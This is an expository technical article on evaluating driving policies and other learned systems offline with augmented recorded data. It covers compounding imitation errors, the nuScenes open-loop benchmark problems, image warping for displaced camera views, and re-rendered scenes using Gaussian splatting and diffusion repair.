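# Augmenting recorded data to test learned systems offline for deployment

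## Why recorded data misrepresents a system that shapes its own inputs

Offline testing means scoring a learned system on recorded data before it is deployed. Nobody gets hurt, and the same recordings can be used to test every new version. The method works well enough for a program that reads X-rays, because misreading one X-ray does not affect which X-ray comes next. But a driving program's actions partly determine what its cameras show next, and the recordings show only what followed from somebody else's driving.

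Human drivers keep their cars near the middle of the lane, so almost every recorded picture shows the road from the middle. A program that steers slightly too far left will soon have to steer using a picture from left of the middle. If it keeps erring, the car will reach the edge of the lane, and the recordings may contain no pictures from there.

A shop's recommender has the same problem. The log lists what customers clicked among the items that the old recommender displayed. A new recommender would display other items, and the log doesn't show whether customers would have clicked on those. In a recorded conversation with a chat model, the user's messages are replies to an older model. If the new model asks a clarifying question where the old one gave an answer, the user's next recorded message no longer fits.

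A *policy* is a rule that turns what a system observes into actions, such as a steering angle, a list of products or a reply. The *tested policy* is the learned system under test. The *recording policy* is the human driver, older model or older system whose actions produced the data. The *recorded distribution* is how often each situation occurs in the data, and the *deployment distribution* is how often each would occur if the tested policy were in use. Data have *coverage* for a tested policy if they contain the situations and actions that the policy would produce.

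In an *open-loop test*, the tester feeds the policy recorded inputs and scores its outputs, which don't change the next input. In a *closed-loop test*, the output determines the next input, in simulation or in the world. An *augmented test set* lies between plain recordings and a full simulation. It contains recorded cases plus altered or generated variants of them, such as a camera view shifted half a metre to the left, or a conversation in which the new model rewrites its own earlier replies.

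Data augmentation is more commonly used in training than in testing. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steered from camera images. Its engineers added artificially shifted and rotated views to the training data so that the network would learn to steer back into the lane. The same kind of view can be used in a test set, but it has to meet a different standard. Even a crude image is good for training if the network drives better after learning from it, while a test image has to produce a score that agrees with what would happen on the road. A network may also pass a test merely because it was trained on the same kind of shifted view.

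### How small errors grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows how much a good score on recorded data can mislead. In imitation learning, a program learns to copy an expert's recorded actions. Suppose the program departs from the expert's action with probability ε in the situations the expert encountered, the task lasts T steps, and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. The program's expected total penalty then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

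If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the figure would be Tε. The extra factor of T comes from the steps after a mistake. At each of the T steps, the program has about an ε chance of leaving the expert's path. In the worst case, it never returns and incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step.

Kieto's driving network makes 20 decisions a second, or 1,200 a minute. At one error in 10,000 decisions, isolated mistakes would average 0.12 a minute, while the bound allows a total loss of 144. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, because the loss cannot exceed 1 per decision (T is the number of decisions and ε is the error rate). At one error in 1,200 decisions, the bound therefore allows failure for the whole minute.

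In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state this as an upper bound that requires ε to be at least as large as the 0-1 loss, which counts any departure from the expert's action as one full error. They note that some problems do reach quadratic growth. They also prove a tighter upper bound, uTε, for the case where ε is measured in the situations that the learned policy itself brings about. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Where the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is, and the cost grows only in proportion to T. An open-loop test on recordings cannot measure this second kind of ε, and an augmented test is an attempt to approximate it without deploying the policy.

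Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that plain copying can keep the growth in error linear if training uses the logarithmic loss, which penalises the program for giving the expert's action a low probability. Their proof assumes a deterministic expert, one policy reused at every step, and a class of candidate policies that includes the expert's own. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* finds that without such assumptions, every algorithm's error grows quadratically in the worst case, even if the algorithm can query the expert as it learns.

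For steering, error can grow faster than quadratically with the number of steps. The 0-1 loss is useless here because a program almost never reproduces a steering angle exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator has a larger error in use than on the expert's data, by a factor that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This happens even though the systems are stable, meaning that disturbances die out on their own. The problem disappears if the expert's recordings cover the possible situations widely enough.

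Researchers still dispute how much of the trouble with real robots comes from compounding errors. *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026) discusses the finding that policies trained by imitation often do better when they carry out a planned series of actions without taking new observations. Having fewer chances to err may not fully explain this, because policies that decide afresh at every step from a delayed observation recover much of the benefit. Still, a tester cannot tell from the error rate on recorded data whether that rate will barely rise or rise enormously once the policy shapes its own inputs. Researchers have also tested how errors on recorded frames relate to driving success in CARLA, a driving simulator.

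### Three policies in one lane

A toy example shows the effect without any probability theory. A car is x metres from the centre of its lane and moves sideways by u metres at each step. The expert uses u = −0.5x, which halves the offset every time. Three learned policies imitate the expert:

- A uses u = −0.5x + 0.02, so it corrects properly but with a slight pull to one side.
- B always uses u = 0.02, whatever the offset.
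- C acts like A within 0.3 m of the centre and like B beyond that.

The expert drove exactly in the centre, so the record contains only x = 0. The expert's action there is 0, and all three policies choose 0.02. An open-loop test therefore gives each policy the same error of 0.02 and does not distinguish between them.

When each policy drives from x = 0, the car under A moves to 0.02, 0.03, 0.035 m and so on, and settles at 0.04 m, where the correction of −0.02 cancels the pull. C does the same, since the car never comes near 0.3 m. Under B, the car moves another 2 cm at every step and is 1 m off centre after 50 steps.

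A tester who suspects a problem like this might place the car at x = +0.5 and x = −0.5, where the expert's actions are −0.25 and +0.25. B still chooses 0.02, so its errors are 0.27 and 0.23, with a mean of 0.25. This test reveals B's flaw, but C gets the same mean error because it fails at positions it would not reach from the centre.

| Policy | Error on the record | Mean error over 50 steps of its own driving | Mean error at x = ±0.5 | Mean error at x = ±0.2 |
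|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.265 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Test cases at ±0.2 m would have given the right ranking, though they understate how badly B performs. Whether C's poor score is fair depends on the road. If a gust of wind can push the car 0.4 m to the positive side, C will drift out of the lane just as B does, and it was right to include such positions in the wider test.

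### Placement error and realism error

The error of an augmented test splits into two parts. Let q be the distribution of cases in the augmented test set and d the deployment distribution. Let L be the true loss, meaning how badly the policy really does in a given situation, and M the loss that the tester measures on the augmented version of that situation. With E for the average over a distribution,

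E_q[M] − E_d[L] = (E_q[L] − E_d[L]) + (E_q[M] − E_q[L]).

The left side is the test score minus the true value. *Placement error*, E_q[L] − E_d[L], arises when the test has its cases in the wrong places or proportions. This error would remain even if every picture and reference answer were perfect. *Realism error*, E_q[M] − E_q[L], arises when an augmented input, reaction or reference answer differs from the real one.

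For policy C, the test at ±0.5 has a placement error of 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. Its realism error is zero because the expert's formula supplied exact reference answers. Suppose instead that the tester had to estimate what the expert would do off centre and arrived at −0.4x. The measured errors become 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B and C. The realism error is +0.03 for A and −0.05 for the other two, so the faulty reference makes the good policy look worse than it is and the bad one look better. C's total error is 0.23 − 0.05 = 0.18. The two parts partly cancel, so a test score close to the truth doesn't prove that both parts are small.

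The test still ranks A above B, even though all its numbers are wrong. *Calibration*, the agreement between the rate a test predicts and the rate later observed, is therefore a stricter requirement than correct ranking.

The same split applies to chat models. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) compares a model's risk on replies it writes itself with its risk on a fixed collection of replies to the same prompts. The gap is at most twice the largest possible loss times the total variation distance between the two reply distributions, which measures how much they differ on a scale from 0 to 1. This bound on placement error is loose, since the factor of two is unnecessary when the loss is never negative. It also helps little where it matters most, because if the model would write none of the collected replies, the distance is 1 and the bound permits any result. The comparison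 also keeps the prompts the same, which is reasonable for a single question but not for a long conversation, where later prompts depend on earlier replies. Importance weights, which count a recorded case more heavily if the tested policy would produce it more often, can reduce placement error, but only where there is coverage.

### The nuScenes episode

The best-known driving example of a misleading test that used only recorded data dates from 2023 and involves nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 driving scenes, mainly from Boston and Singapore. Planners had to plot the car's path for the next three seconds. They were usually scored on their average distance from the human driver's path and the share of their plans that resulted in collisions.

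In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) tested a small network that used no camera or lidar. Its 21 inputs gave the car's recent positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Its average distance from the human path was 0.29 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 1.03 m for UniAD, two planners that used cameras. Yet the network, which the researchers called a toy, could not have driven a real car.

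The recent positions were open to objection because a human driver had produced them. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) left them out and kept only the command and the car's current motion, its "ego status". Their network still had a planning error of only 0.35 m, compared with 0.37 m for VAD and 0.46 m for UniAD in versions whose planners also received the ego status. When Li and colleagues fed VAD blank images, its object detection failed completely, but its planning error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 m. With the images intact and the ego status changed to that of a stationary car, the error rose to 6.16 m.

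Their main explanation is that 73.9% of the nuScenes data is straight driving, where continuing as before is usually correct. Another cause, more closely related to the problem of self-shaped inputs, is probably that the recorded speed came from a human who was watching the road. A driver who has seen a red light is already braking, so a network can continue the braking without detecting the light. In deployment, the speed would result from the network's own earlier decisions, and it would no longer have this help.

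Li and colleagues exposed part of the problem on the same recordings with a better measure, how often plans crossed the edge of the road. The network without cameras did worse (2.93%) than VAD (2.47%) or UniAD (1.59%). This measure is also flawed, because the version of VAD whose input indicated that the car was standing still got the lowest rate, 1.23%, by planning not to move.

Benchmarks have since changed. *NAVSIM* (2024) discards scenes that a car could manage by holding its speed and heading. On the remaining scenes, that strategy scores 22% and the human driver 95%. The score now depends on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort instead of closeness to the human path. Harder scenes generally seem to make open-loop tests more useful. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which uses more varied driving situations, the camera-free network of Zhai and colleagues had the largest open-loop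 error and also drove worst in closed loop. *DriveE2E* still treats closed-loop testing as essential.

The original version of NAVSIM leaves out the reactions of other road users and, as *BLUE* (2026) points out, errors that compound over a longer drive. According to *SV-WAM* (2026), the second version scores a planner on the recorded scene, then adds a stage that scores it under harder conditions, where all methods do markedly worse. By October 2026 researchers were combining such tests with simulation. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) also uses HUGSIM to test planners trained only on NAVSIM data. HUGSIM is a closed-loop simulator reconstructed from real camera images, in which the surrounding vehicles react to the car.

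## Displaced camera views, injected noise and image warping

The cheapest way to get pictures from near the edge of the lane is to mount extra cameras. A camera half a metre to the left of the main one films roughly what the main camera would film if the car were half a metre further left. The driver can stay in the middle of the lane, and the images are real photographs of the road.

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how NVIDIA's engineers began with three cameras behind the windscreen of the recording car. PilotNet steered from the middle camera alone, and the outer two supplied off-centre views. But the outer cameras added only two positions and faced the same way as the car, whereas a car that has drifted usually also points slightly in the wrong direction. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (Bojarski, Chen and colleagues,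 2020) recounts how the team learned this from a small wheeled robot that followed a path for a few tens of metres and then wandered off it. The robot's network had trained on shifted views but not on rotated ones, and adding rotated views fixed the problem. A test set containing only shifted views would probably have missed the fault.

Another method is to disturb the car during recording. At random moments, software adds a brief push to the steering, and the driver has to correct it. The recording then shows the car going off centre and recovering, and successive frames are consistent because the car moved that way. The tester has to treat the driver's own command as the correct action and exclude the push, which is the error. The method is awkward on public roads because every push moves a real car in traffic. It also yields only the positions that the pushes lead to, so short pushes provide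 little information about a minute of steady drift.

### Warping a picture to a new position

For all other positions, engineers distort a recorded picture until it looks as if a camera had taken it from somewhere else. The simplest warp assumes that the road is a flat plane. Suppose a point has coordinates X relative to the real camera and X′ = RX + T relative to the imagined one, where R is a rotation and T a displacement. Let c be the real camera's height above the road. Let N be a vector of length 1 that points from the camera towards the road at a right angle to it, so that N·X = c for every point on the road. For those points, T is the same as T(N·X)/c, and therefore

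X′ = (R + TNᵀ/c)X.

A pixel gives the direction of a point but not its distance. That is enough here, because doubling X simply doubles X′. If K is the matrix that turns directions into pixel positions, then

H = K(R + TNᵀ/c)K⁻¹

sends each road pixel to its place in the new picture. Geometers call H a plane-induced *homography*. *MonoPP* (2024) and *Monocular Road Planar Parallax Estimation* (2021) use it in this form, while authors who point N away from the road have a minus sign in place of the plus.

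For a camera that looks straight ahead over a level road and moves s metres to the right, T is (−s, 0, 0), and the formula simplifies so that a road pixel v pixels below the horizon moves left by sv/c pixels. NVIDIA's engineers similarly skewed the part of the image below the horizon in proportion to the distance from the horizon, and left everything above it unchanged, as if it were infinitely far away.

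The warp treats each pixel as the spot where its line of sight meets the road, so it moves anything above the road by the wrong amount. Seen from a camera 1.5 m up, a number plate 10 m ahead and 0.75 m above the road is in line with a patch of road 20 m ahead. The warp moves the plate as it would move that patch, which is half as far as it should. In general, for a camera at height c, the warp moves a point at height h by 1 − h/c times the correct amount. The table gives figures for this camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a shift of 0.5 m to the right. Everything in it is 10 m ahead and should move 50 pixels to the left.

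| Point | Height | Movement to the left under H | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane marking | 0 m | 50 pixels | 0 pixels |
| Top of a kerb | 0.15 m | 45 pixels | 5 pixels |
| Number plate | 0.75 m | 25 pixels | 25 pixels |
| Roof of a car | 1.5 m | 0 pixels | 50 pixels |
| Road sign | 3 m | −50 pixels | 100 pixels |

The sign moves in the wrong direction, so leaving it in place, as NVIDIA's rule does, halves the error. The five pixels at the kerb correspond to 5 cm. If the imagined car has moved towards a kerb on its right, the foot of the kerb is in the correct place but the top edge looks 5 cm too far away. A parked car is distorted more, because its wheels move half a metre while its roof does not move.

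A warp also can't show a surface that the recording camera didn't see. If a van hid a cyclist from the driver, a step to the left might bring the cyclist into view, but the recording contains no pixels of the cyclist, so the warp stretches the van instead. Anything beyond the sides of the recorded frame is missing too. Estimating a depth for every pixel, as comma.ai's reprojection simulator does, can straighten the leaning objects but doesn't reveal what they hid. Rotating the camera in place is much easier to simulate. With T = 0, the formula no longer depends on the road plane, and the warp is exact for objects at any height.

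The distortions are also systematic. For a sideways shift, the error in pixels is fsh/(cz), where f is the focal length and z the distance to the object, so it depends on the ratio of height to distance. In *Deep Planar Parallax for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2023) use this relationship by warping one video frame onto the next as if the world were flat. A network then estimates the shape of the scene from the remaining misalignment. A driving network might similarly use such errors to infer how far the tester has moved the camera.

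### Choosing the correct action

An open-loop test on a displaced view needs a reference action that the recording doesn't contain. The driver's steering was right for the middle of the lane and wouldn't bring a displaced car back there. Bojarski and colleagues labeled each displaced training image with the steering command that would return the car to the desired position and heading in two seconds.

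The choice of two seconds matters a good deal. If a car starts parallel to the lane at an offset x from the centre, it can return by steering towards the centre for half the available time t and straightening up equally sharply in the other half. This takes a sideways acceleration of 4x/t². For an offset of half a metre, that is 0.5 m/s² for a return in two seconds and 0.125 m/s² for a return in four. A policy that takes four seconds therefore starts with a quarter of the reference steering and gets a large error, although passengers may well prefer the ride. In the lane example, too, a wrong reference made the bad policies look better than they were.

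Injected noise gives a firmer reference because a driver actually made the recovery, though it shows only how that one driver recovered. NVIDIA later had its network predict a path instead of a steering angle, and used the middle of the lane, as marked by human labellers, as the correct path. A separate controller then decided how sharply to steer towards the predicted path. This approach still assumes that the car should be in the middle of the lane, so a policy that moves over to give a cyclist room would score badly.

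### The 2016 simulator

A closed-loop test can do without reference actions, since it can score where the car ends up. Bojarski and colleagues built an early one from recorded video. It worked as follows:

1. People marked the position of the lane centre for each frame of a recorded drive, because the human driver had not always kept to it.
2. The simulator warped the first frame to match the virtual car's position in the lane and passed it to the network, which returned a steering command.
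3. A mathematical model of the vehicle took this command, along with the human driver's recorded commands, and computed the car's new position and heading.
4. The simulator warped the next frame to fit and passed it to the network, and so on through the recording.
5. Whenever the car was more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted one intervention and put the car back where it belonged.

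The team assumed that a real intervention would take six seconds, including the time to re-centre the car and restart the system. The score was

autonomy = (1 − 6 × number of interventions / elapsed seconds) × 100%.

Ten interventions in 600 seconds, at six seconds each, give 1 − 60/600, or 90%. The resets keep the car within a metre of the lane centre, which limits how far the simulator has to warp an image. They also make it impossible to tell how serious a mistake would have been, since a network about to hit a wall gets the same six-second penalty as one that would have corrected itself at 1.1 m. Because the simulator replays a recording, the other cars do not react to the virtual car.

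The test recordings covered about three hours and 100 miles of driving in New Jersey. On the road, the network steered for about 98% of the time on a typical local trip, not counting turns and lane changes. It also steered for 10 miles on a motorway without any intervention. These results suggest that the network steers well, but the paper gives no simulated score for the same trips, so they don't show whether the simulator's percentages were accurate.

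### Networks that steered by the distortions

By 2020 the tool had become the Augmented Resimulator. It counted a failure when a wheel touched the edge of the lane, and its main score was the average distance between failures. Bojarski and colleagues write that these scores had tracked performance on the road through successive versions of PilotNet. In mid-2019, however, the simulated distance between failures kept rising while the real car became less stable.

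The first clue came when recordings with lane changes were accidentally included in the test set, and networks that had only learned to stay in lane changed lanes perfectly. They were following distortions in the warped images. Upright objects lean more the further the virtual car is from the real car's position, so the lean shows the way back to the path the human drove. The training images had the same distortions and used the human's path as the reference, so a network that followed the distortions did well both in training and in the simulator. Camera images on the road aren't warped, so the network can't use this cue there. Some networks found the human's path even in synthetic images of a perfectly flat world, apparently by using pixel-level traces that people can't see. Better geometry alone may therefore not solve the problem.

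To detect whether a network was steering by the warping distortions, the engineers drove the same motorway twice, once near the left edge of the lane and once near the right, and ran the simulator on both recordings. A network that steers by the road takes the same line each time, while one that steers by the distortions moves towards the side where the human drove. In the simplest case, the score is the network's offset divided by the human's, so a network that strays 0.5 m each way when the human strayed 1 m scores 50%. The full formula first subtracts any constant pull to one side, because a network can drive badly for reasons unrelated to warping.

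Networks that learned from human paths often scored above 50%. Those that used the marked lane centre as the reference scored below 5% and drove very well on the road. The human drivers typically wandered about 20 cm from the centre, and because this offset was random, the distortion no longer indicated the correct path.

The realism error of a warped image therefore depends on the network being tested. The same test set gave accurate scores for some networks and inflated scores for others, which can also change their ranking. In another check, the engineers moved a camera between two known positions, warped one image to match the other, and subtracted the two. This can confirm that the warp is correct, but not whether a network is using the remaining differences to score better.

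### Steering error and driving success in CARLA

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how much displaced views improve an open-loop test. They used the CARLA simulator, where they could both record data and let every network drive. They trained 45 models, varying the amount of data (from 0.2 to 80 hours), the network's depth, the loss function and other settings, and evaluated each model at several stages of its training. Each evaluation consisted of 25 attempts to reach a destination, and the main results come from a town and weather that were not in the training data. The networks controlled only the steering, while CARLA's automated expert controlled the throttle and brake.

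The researchers then compared success rate with mean squared steering error on recorded data, using only the half of the models that scored better on this offline measure. The correlations were negative, since success falls as error rises, so only their sizes are given here. The correlation was 0.39 with a single forward camera and no noise, 0.54 on recordings with noise in the steering, and 0.77 with three cameras. Squaring these figures shows that 15%, 29% and 59% of the variation in success is associated with steering error.

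These side cameras were turned 30 degrees to the left and right, not moved sideways. A car that keeps its lane would hardly ever point that far off course, so the views were poorly chosen for predicting a failure rate, though they still helped to rank the models. CARLA rendered each view directly, so the images had no warping errors. Views made by warping photographs might therefore bring a smaller improvement than the rise to 0.77. The three correlations may also describe different sets of models, because each was calculated on the half that scored better on its own offline measure.

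Changing the metric helped almost as much. On the plain recordings from one camera, mean absolute error had a correlation of 0.61, while sorting the steering into left, straight and right and counting mismatches gave 0.65.

Models with similar average steering errors can drive very differently. Codevilla and colleagues compared two such models. One drove straight well enough but crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trials. A turn lasts only a few seconds, so it barely affects an average over hours of driving. Their results for the unfamiliar town also include two models with the same squared error of 0.0066 but success rates of 4% and 56% (1 and 14 of 25 trials).

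The models drove only in simulation, though the researchers also applied their measures to real dashboard videos. They expected the weak link between steering error and driving performance to carry over to real roads, but were unsure about the details.

### The 2025 re-examination

In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) repeated the comparison under harder conditions. They tested 82 variants of TransFuser, a network that combines camera images with lidar, on 36 CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Their main measure of driving was CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other infractions. The left-straight-right measure, which had done best in 2018, had a correlation of only 0.22. The correlation for another 2018 measure, which counts how often the steering error exceeds 10% of the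 expert's steering angle, fell less, from 0.64 to 0.56.

Their own measure gives more weight to recorded situations where the tested policy's output is uncertain, without adding new situations. The tester runs the network several times on the same input, each time switching off a random part of it, and computes the variance of the outputs, u. The error on that input is then multiplied by u^γ, where γ sets how strongly uncertainty affects the result. The final score combines several of these weighted errors, using tuned weights.

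This score had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score, 0.08 above the best earlier measure. Using several separately trained networks to estimate the uncertainty raised the correlation to 0.80 but took more computation. Many of the 82 variants are the same network saved at another stage of training or run with some of its units switched off, so they are less diverse than 82 separate networks would be. The method only reweights existing data, so it can't make up for situations missing from it.

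Aich and colleagues also tested small real vehicles, but tests with full-size cars remain to be done. Indoors, a small robot car handled traffic lights and mechanical toys crossing its path, and the uncertainty-weighted error had the highest correlation with all five measures of driving. Results were mixed for a converted radio-controlled car on longer routes across a pedestrian plaza. The uncertainty-weighted error was the best predictor of success, but the ordinary error in steering and throttle predicted the Driving Score better.

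### When noise in training changes the correlation

Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) report the strongest correlation of all in *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*. Their network receives an image, the car's speed and its own previous steering, throttle and brake commands. During training they added random noise to these four numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for the commands and 1 for the speed, which ran from 0 to 10. They trained the model several times with and without the noise and had it drive in CARLA. The correlation between error on recorded data and success rate was −0.64 without the noise and −0.92 with it. Without the noise, models whose errors differed by only 0.0001 could differ by 20 percentage points in success rate.

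The noise was added during training, so it changed the models, not the test. The recorded data contain few combinations of speed and commands, because the car is mostly either standing still or at full throttle. Two networks can agree on these combinations and behave quite differently on the rest. Training with noise exposes a network to many more combinations. The remaining differences between networks trained this way probably come from how well they interpret the road image, which tests on recordings do measure. The figure of −0.92 therefore holds for this network trained in this way. The same recordings may predict success much less well for a network that has learned to rely on the car's exact speed, as the nuScenes planners did.

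## Re-rendered scenes and generated video

A warp only rearranges the pixels of one photograph, so it can't show the side of a van that the camera missed. But a recorded drive contains hundreds of photographs from slightly different places. Software can combine them into a 3D model of the street, and a tester can then render the view from a virtual camera placed anywhere in it.

### Building the scene

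The software first works out where the camera was and which way it pointed in each frame. It finds the same points in many frames, such as the corners of a window, and solves for the camera positions that fit them all. It then fits a model of the scene to the images.

One kind of model is a *radiance field*, a neural network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To colour one pixel, the renderer queries the network at many points along the line of sight and blends the results. The pictures look realistic, but the many queries make rendering slow.

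*3D Gaussian splatting* replaces the network with a long list of soft-edged ellipsoids called Gaussians. Each has a position, a shape, an opacity and a colour that can vary with the viewing direction. In *Real2Sim*, Huang, Azfar and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula for the colour of a pixel, which amounts to

C = α₁c₁ + (1 − α₁)α₂c₂ + (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)α₃c₃ + …

The Gaussians are numbered from nearest to farthest, c is a Gaussian's colour, and α is its opacity at that pixel. If a red Gaussian with opacity 0.6 lies in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5, red contributes 60% of the colour and blue contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. The remaining 20% comes from whatever lies behind them.

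To fit the Gaussians, the software renders a recorded view, compares the result with the photograph and adjusts the Gaussians slightly to reduce the difference. It also splits or copies Gaussians where the picture still lacks detail. Huang and colleagues ran 50,000 of these steps for each scene. They could then render about 28 frames a second on one graphics card.

The basic method assumes that nothing moves, so a car that drove past during the recording would leave a smear. To avoid this, developers track each vehicle and give it its own cluster of Gaussians, with a position and rotation for every moment. This also makes the scene editable. For example, Huang and colleagues moved a black car from the left lane to the centre lane and turned a white one by 15 degrees.

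### Away from the recorded path

Photographs from a single drive may not fully determine the geometry of a scene. Suppose a small object is 20 m straight ahead at camera height, but the fitted scene places it 21 m away. As long as the car drives straight towards it, the object appears in the middle of the image at either distance. The rendered images therefore nearly match the photographs, and comparing the two does little to correct the error. A virtual camera s metres to one side should show the object fs/20 pixels from the middle, where f is the focal length in pixels, but shows it at fs/21. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the error is 1.2 pixels after a shift of half a metre, 7 pixels after 3 m and 14 pixels after 6 m.

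Lane markings have the same problem. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin et al., 2024) shows a road whose lanes look badly bent from a new position because the Gaussians on its surface fit only the recorded views. Training on depth as well didn't help, since misplaced Gaussians can still produce a depth image that looks correct.

Researchers usually check a reconstructed scene by leaving some frames out of the fit and then rendering them. A car travelling at 36 km/h with a ten-frame-per-second camera moves one metre between frames, so each omitted frame lies on the same line as the frames before and after it, a metre from each. An object reconstructed at the wrong distance can still appear in the right place in all three. A good score on such frames is therefore weak evidence that the view from the next lane will be correct.

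Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) collected 345 videos of places that cars had filmed more than once for their *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*. In one test, they fitted scenes to images from one lane and compared the renderings with real photographs from another. They measured pixel accuracy with PSNR, where a loss of 10 decibels (dB) means ten times the mean squared error. Ordinary Gaussian splatting scored 21.4 dB on frames left out of the fitting and 16.4 dB in the other lane, so its mean squared error was about three times as high in the other lane. The nine methods tested lost 5.1 dB on average. Part of this loss may come from changes between drives, such as the light or the parked cars.

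The ranking of methods can also change. *ReconDreamer#* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on drives from the Waymo data set. Street Gaussians only reconstructs the scene, FreeVS generates views using lidar, and the other two methods in this table add generated views to a reconstruction.

| Method | PSNR on the recorded path | FID at 3 m | FID at 6 m | Vehicle overlap at 6 m |
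|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street Gaussians | 36.5 | 131 | 213 | 0.37 |
| DriveDreamer4D | 34.4 | 113 | 262 | 0.16 |
| FreeVS | 26.6 | 104 | 121 | 0.47 |
| ReconDreamer# | 36.9 | 66 | 95 | 0.53 |

FID compares the overall statistics of rendered and real images, and lower is better. Vehicle overlap measures how well a detector's boxes on the rendered images match the vehicles' known positions, and 1 is a perfect match. FreeVS is last by a wide margin on the recorded path but second on both measures at 6 m. Street Gaussians has a higher PSNR than FreeVS but is a worse simulator for a double lane change.

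FID is popular because it needs no photograph from the new position, but *FlexDrive* (2025) warns that it measures detail unreliably. It doesn't show whether a particular lane marking is in the right place. Even perfect pictures from 6 m to the side would differ somewhat from the recorded ones, so some of the rise in FID with distance probably isn't caused by rendering errors.

None of these works gives a distance from the recorded path within which a tester can trust the rendering. *WildCity* (2026) compares three methods on long city drives and finds that all of them perform worse at 1 m, 3 m and 5 m from the path. On the PandaSet driving dataset, ReconDreamer# has an FID of 13 on the path, 53 at 2 m and 64 at 3 m. NeuRAD and UniSim, two older radiance-field systems, reach 72 and 75 at 2 m. ReconDreamer# therefore scores better at 3 m than the older systems do at 2 m, but most of its decline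 happens within the first 2 m. Results also depend heavily on the recording. At 3 m, Liu and colleagues report a vehicle overlap of 0.60 on Waymo but only 0.38 on nuScenes.

A drift of a few tens of centimetres is therefore much safer to simulate than a lane change. In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran three driving policies on real nuScenes frames and on renderings of the same drives, and the policies' errors on the two were very close. This supports using renderings along the recorded path, but the comparison didn't cover other positions. They also discarded simulated training drives that strayed beyond a set distance. Running the policy on real and rendered images from the next lane would be a better check for a lane change, and the recordings of Han and colleagues contain suitable pairs.

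### Repair by diffusion models

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. After training on photographs, it can also turn a damaged rendering into a clean picture. Engineers render the scene from a displaced path, use the diffusion model to repair the frames, and refit the scene to both the recorded and repaired images.

The repair model needs training pairs of a damaged image and the true one, and true images exist only on the recorded path. Earlier versions of ReconDreamer obtained damaged images by stopping the fit too early. This makes pictures blurry, but the damage differs from what a sideways shift causes. ReconDreamer# goes there and back instead:

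1. It renders the drive from a displaced path.
2. It fits a new scene to those renderings alone.
3. It uses the new scene to render the original path, which is now the displaced one.
4. It pairs the results with the real photographs and trains the repair model on them.

Three rounds of this lowered the FID at 6 m from 108 to 95. Liu and colleagues also tested their scenes against real photographs from another lane, with moving objects masked out. ReconDreamer# scored 21.6 dB, compared with 15.1 dB for Street Gaussians. Repair has improved since 2024, when Han and colleagues concluded that diffusion models didn't solve the problem of large changes in viewpoint. The one such method they tested did slightly worse in another lane than ordinary Gaussian splatting.

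Rendered images can look more realistic while their geometry becomes less accurate. When Liu and colleagues added the new training method without their improved model of the road surface, the FID at 6 m improved from 112 to 100, but the match between rendered and true lane lines fell from 56.6 to 56.0. With both changes, the lane-line match rose to 58.3.

In *ConFixGS*, Song, Cai and colleagues (2026) try to limit invented detail from the diffusion model. They estimate where each repaired pixel lies in space, look up the same spot in nearby photographs and measure the average colour difference e. The pixel's weight in the new fit is exp(−e²/2σ²), which falls from 1 for a perfect match towards 0 as e grows, at a rate set by σ. If no photograph shows the spot, the pixel gets a fixed, conservative weight.

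Testers most need to know about such spots. If a van hid a cyclist throughout the recording, the diffusion model may well fill the gap with an empty road. A hole or smear would at least show the tester that the image is unreliable, but a clean picture gives no warning. *PRG-Fusion* (2026) describes holes in plain reconstructions where a shift exposes new areas, and generated views that tend to include structures conflicting with the recording. It adds that repair may blur lane markings or distort nearby vehicles.

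Edited scenes need further repair because an inserted car often has the wrong lighting, and correcting it frame by frame can make it flicker. The repair model in *RealityBridge*, by Wu, Pang and colleagues (2026), processes the video as a whole and uses outlines and object masks to preserve the layout. After the main training, it still occasionally altered distant structures. The team then added a final training stage that rewards attractive pictures and correctly placed vehicle boxes. The alterations they describe are minor, but a pedestrian or traffic light far ahead may be only a few pixels high, so even a minor alteration could distort it.

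### What three test platforms keep and invent

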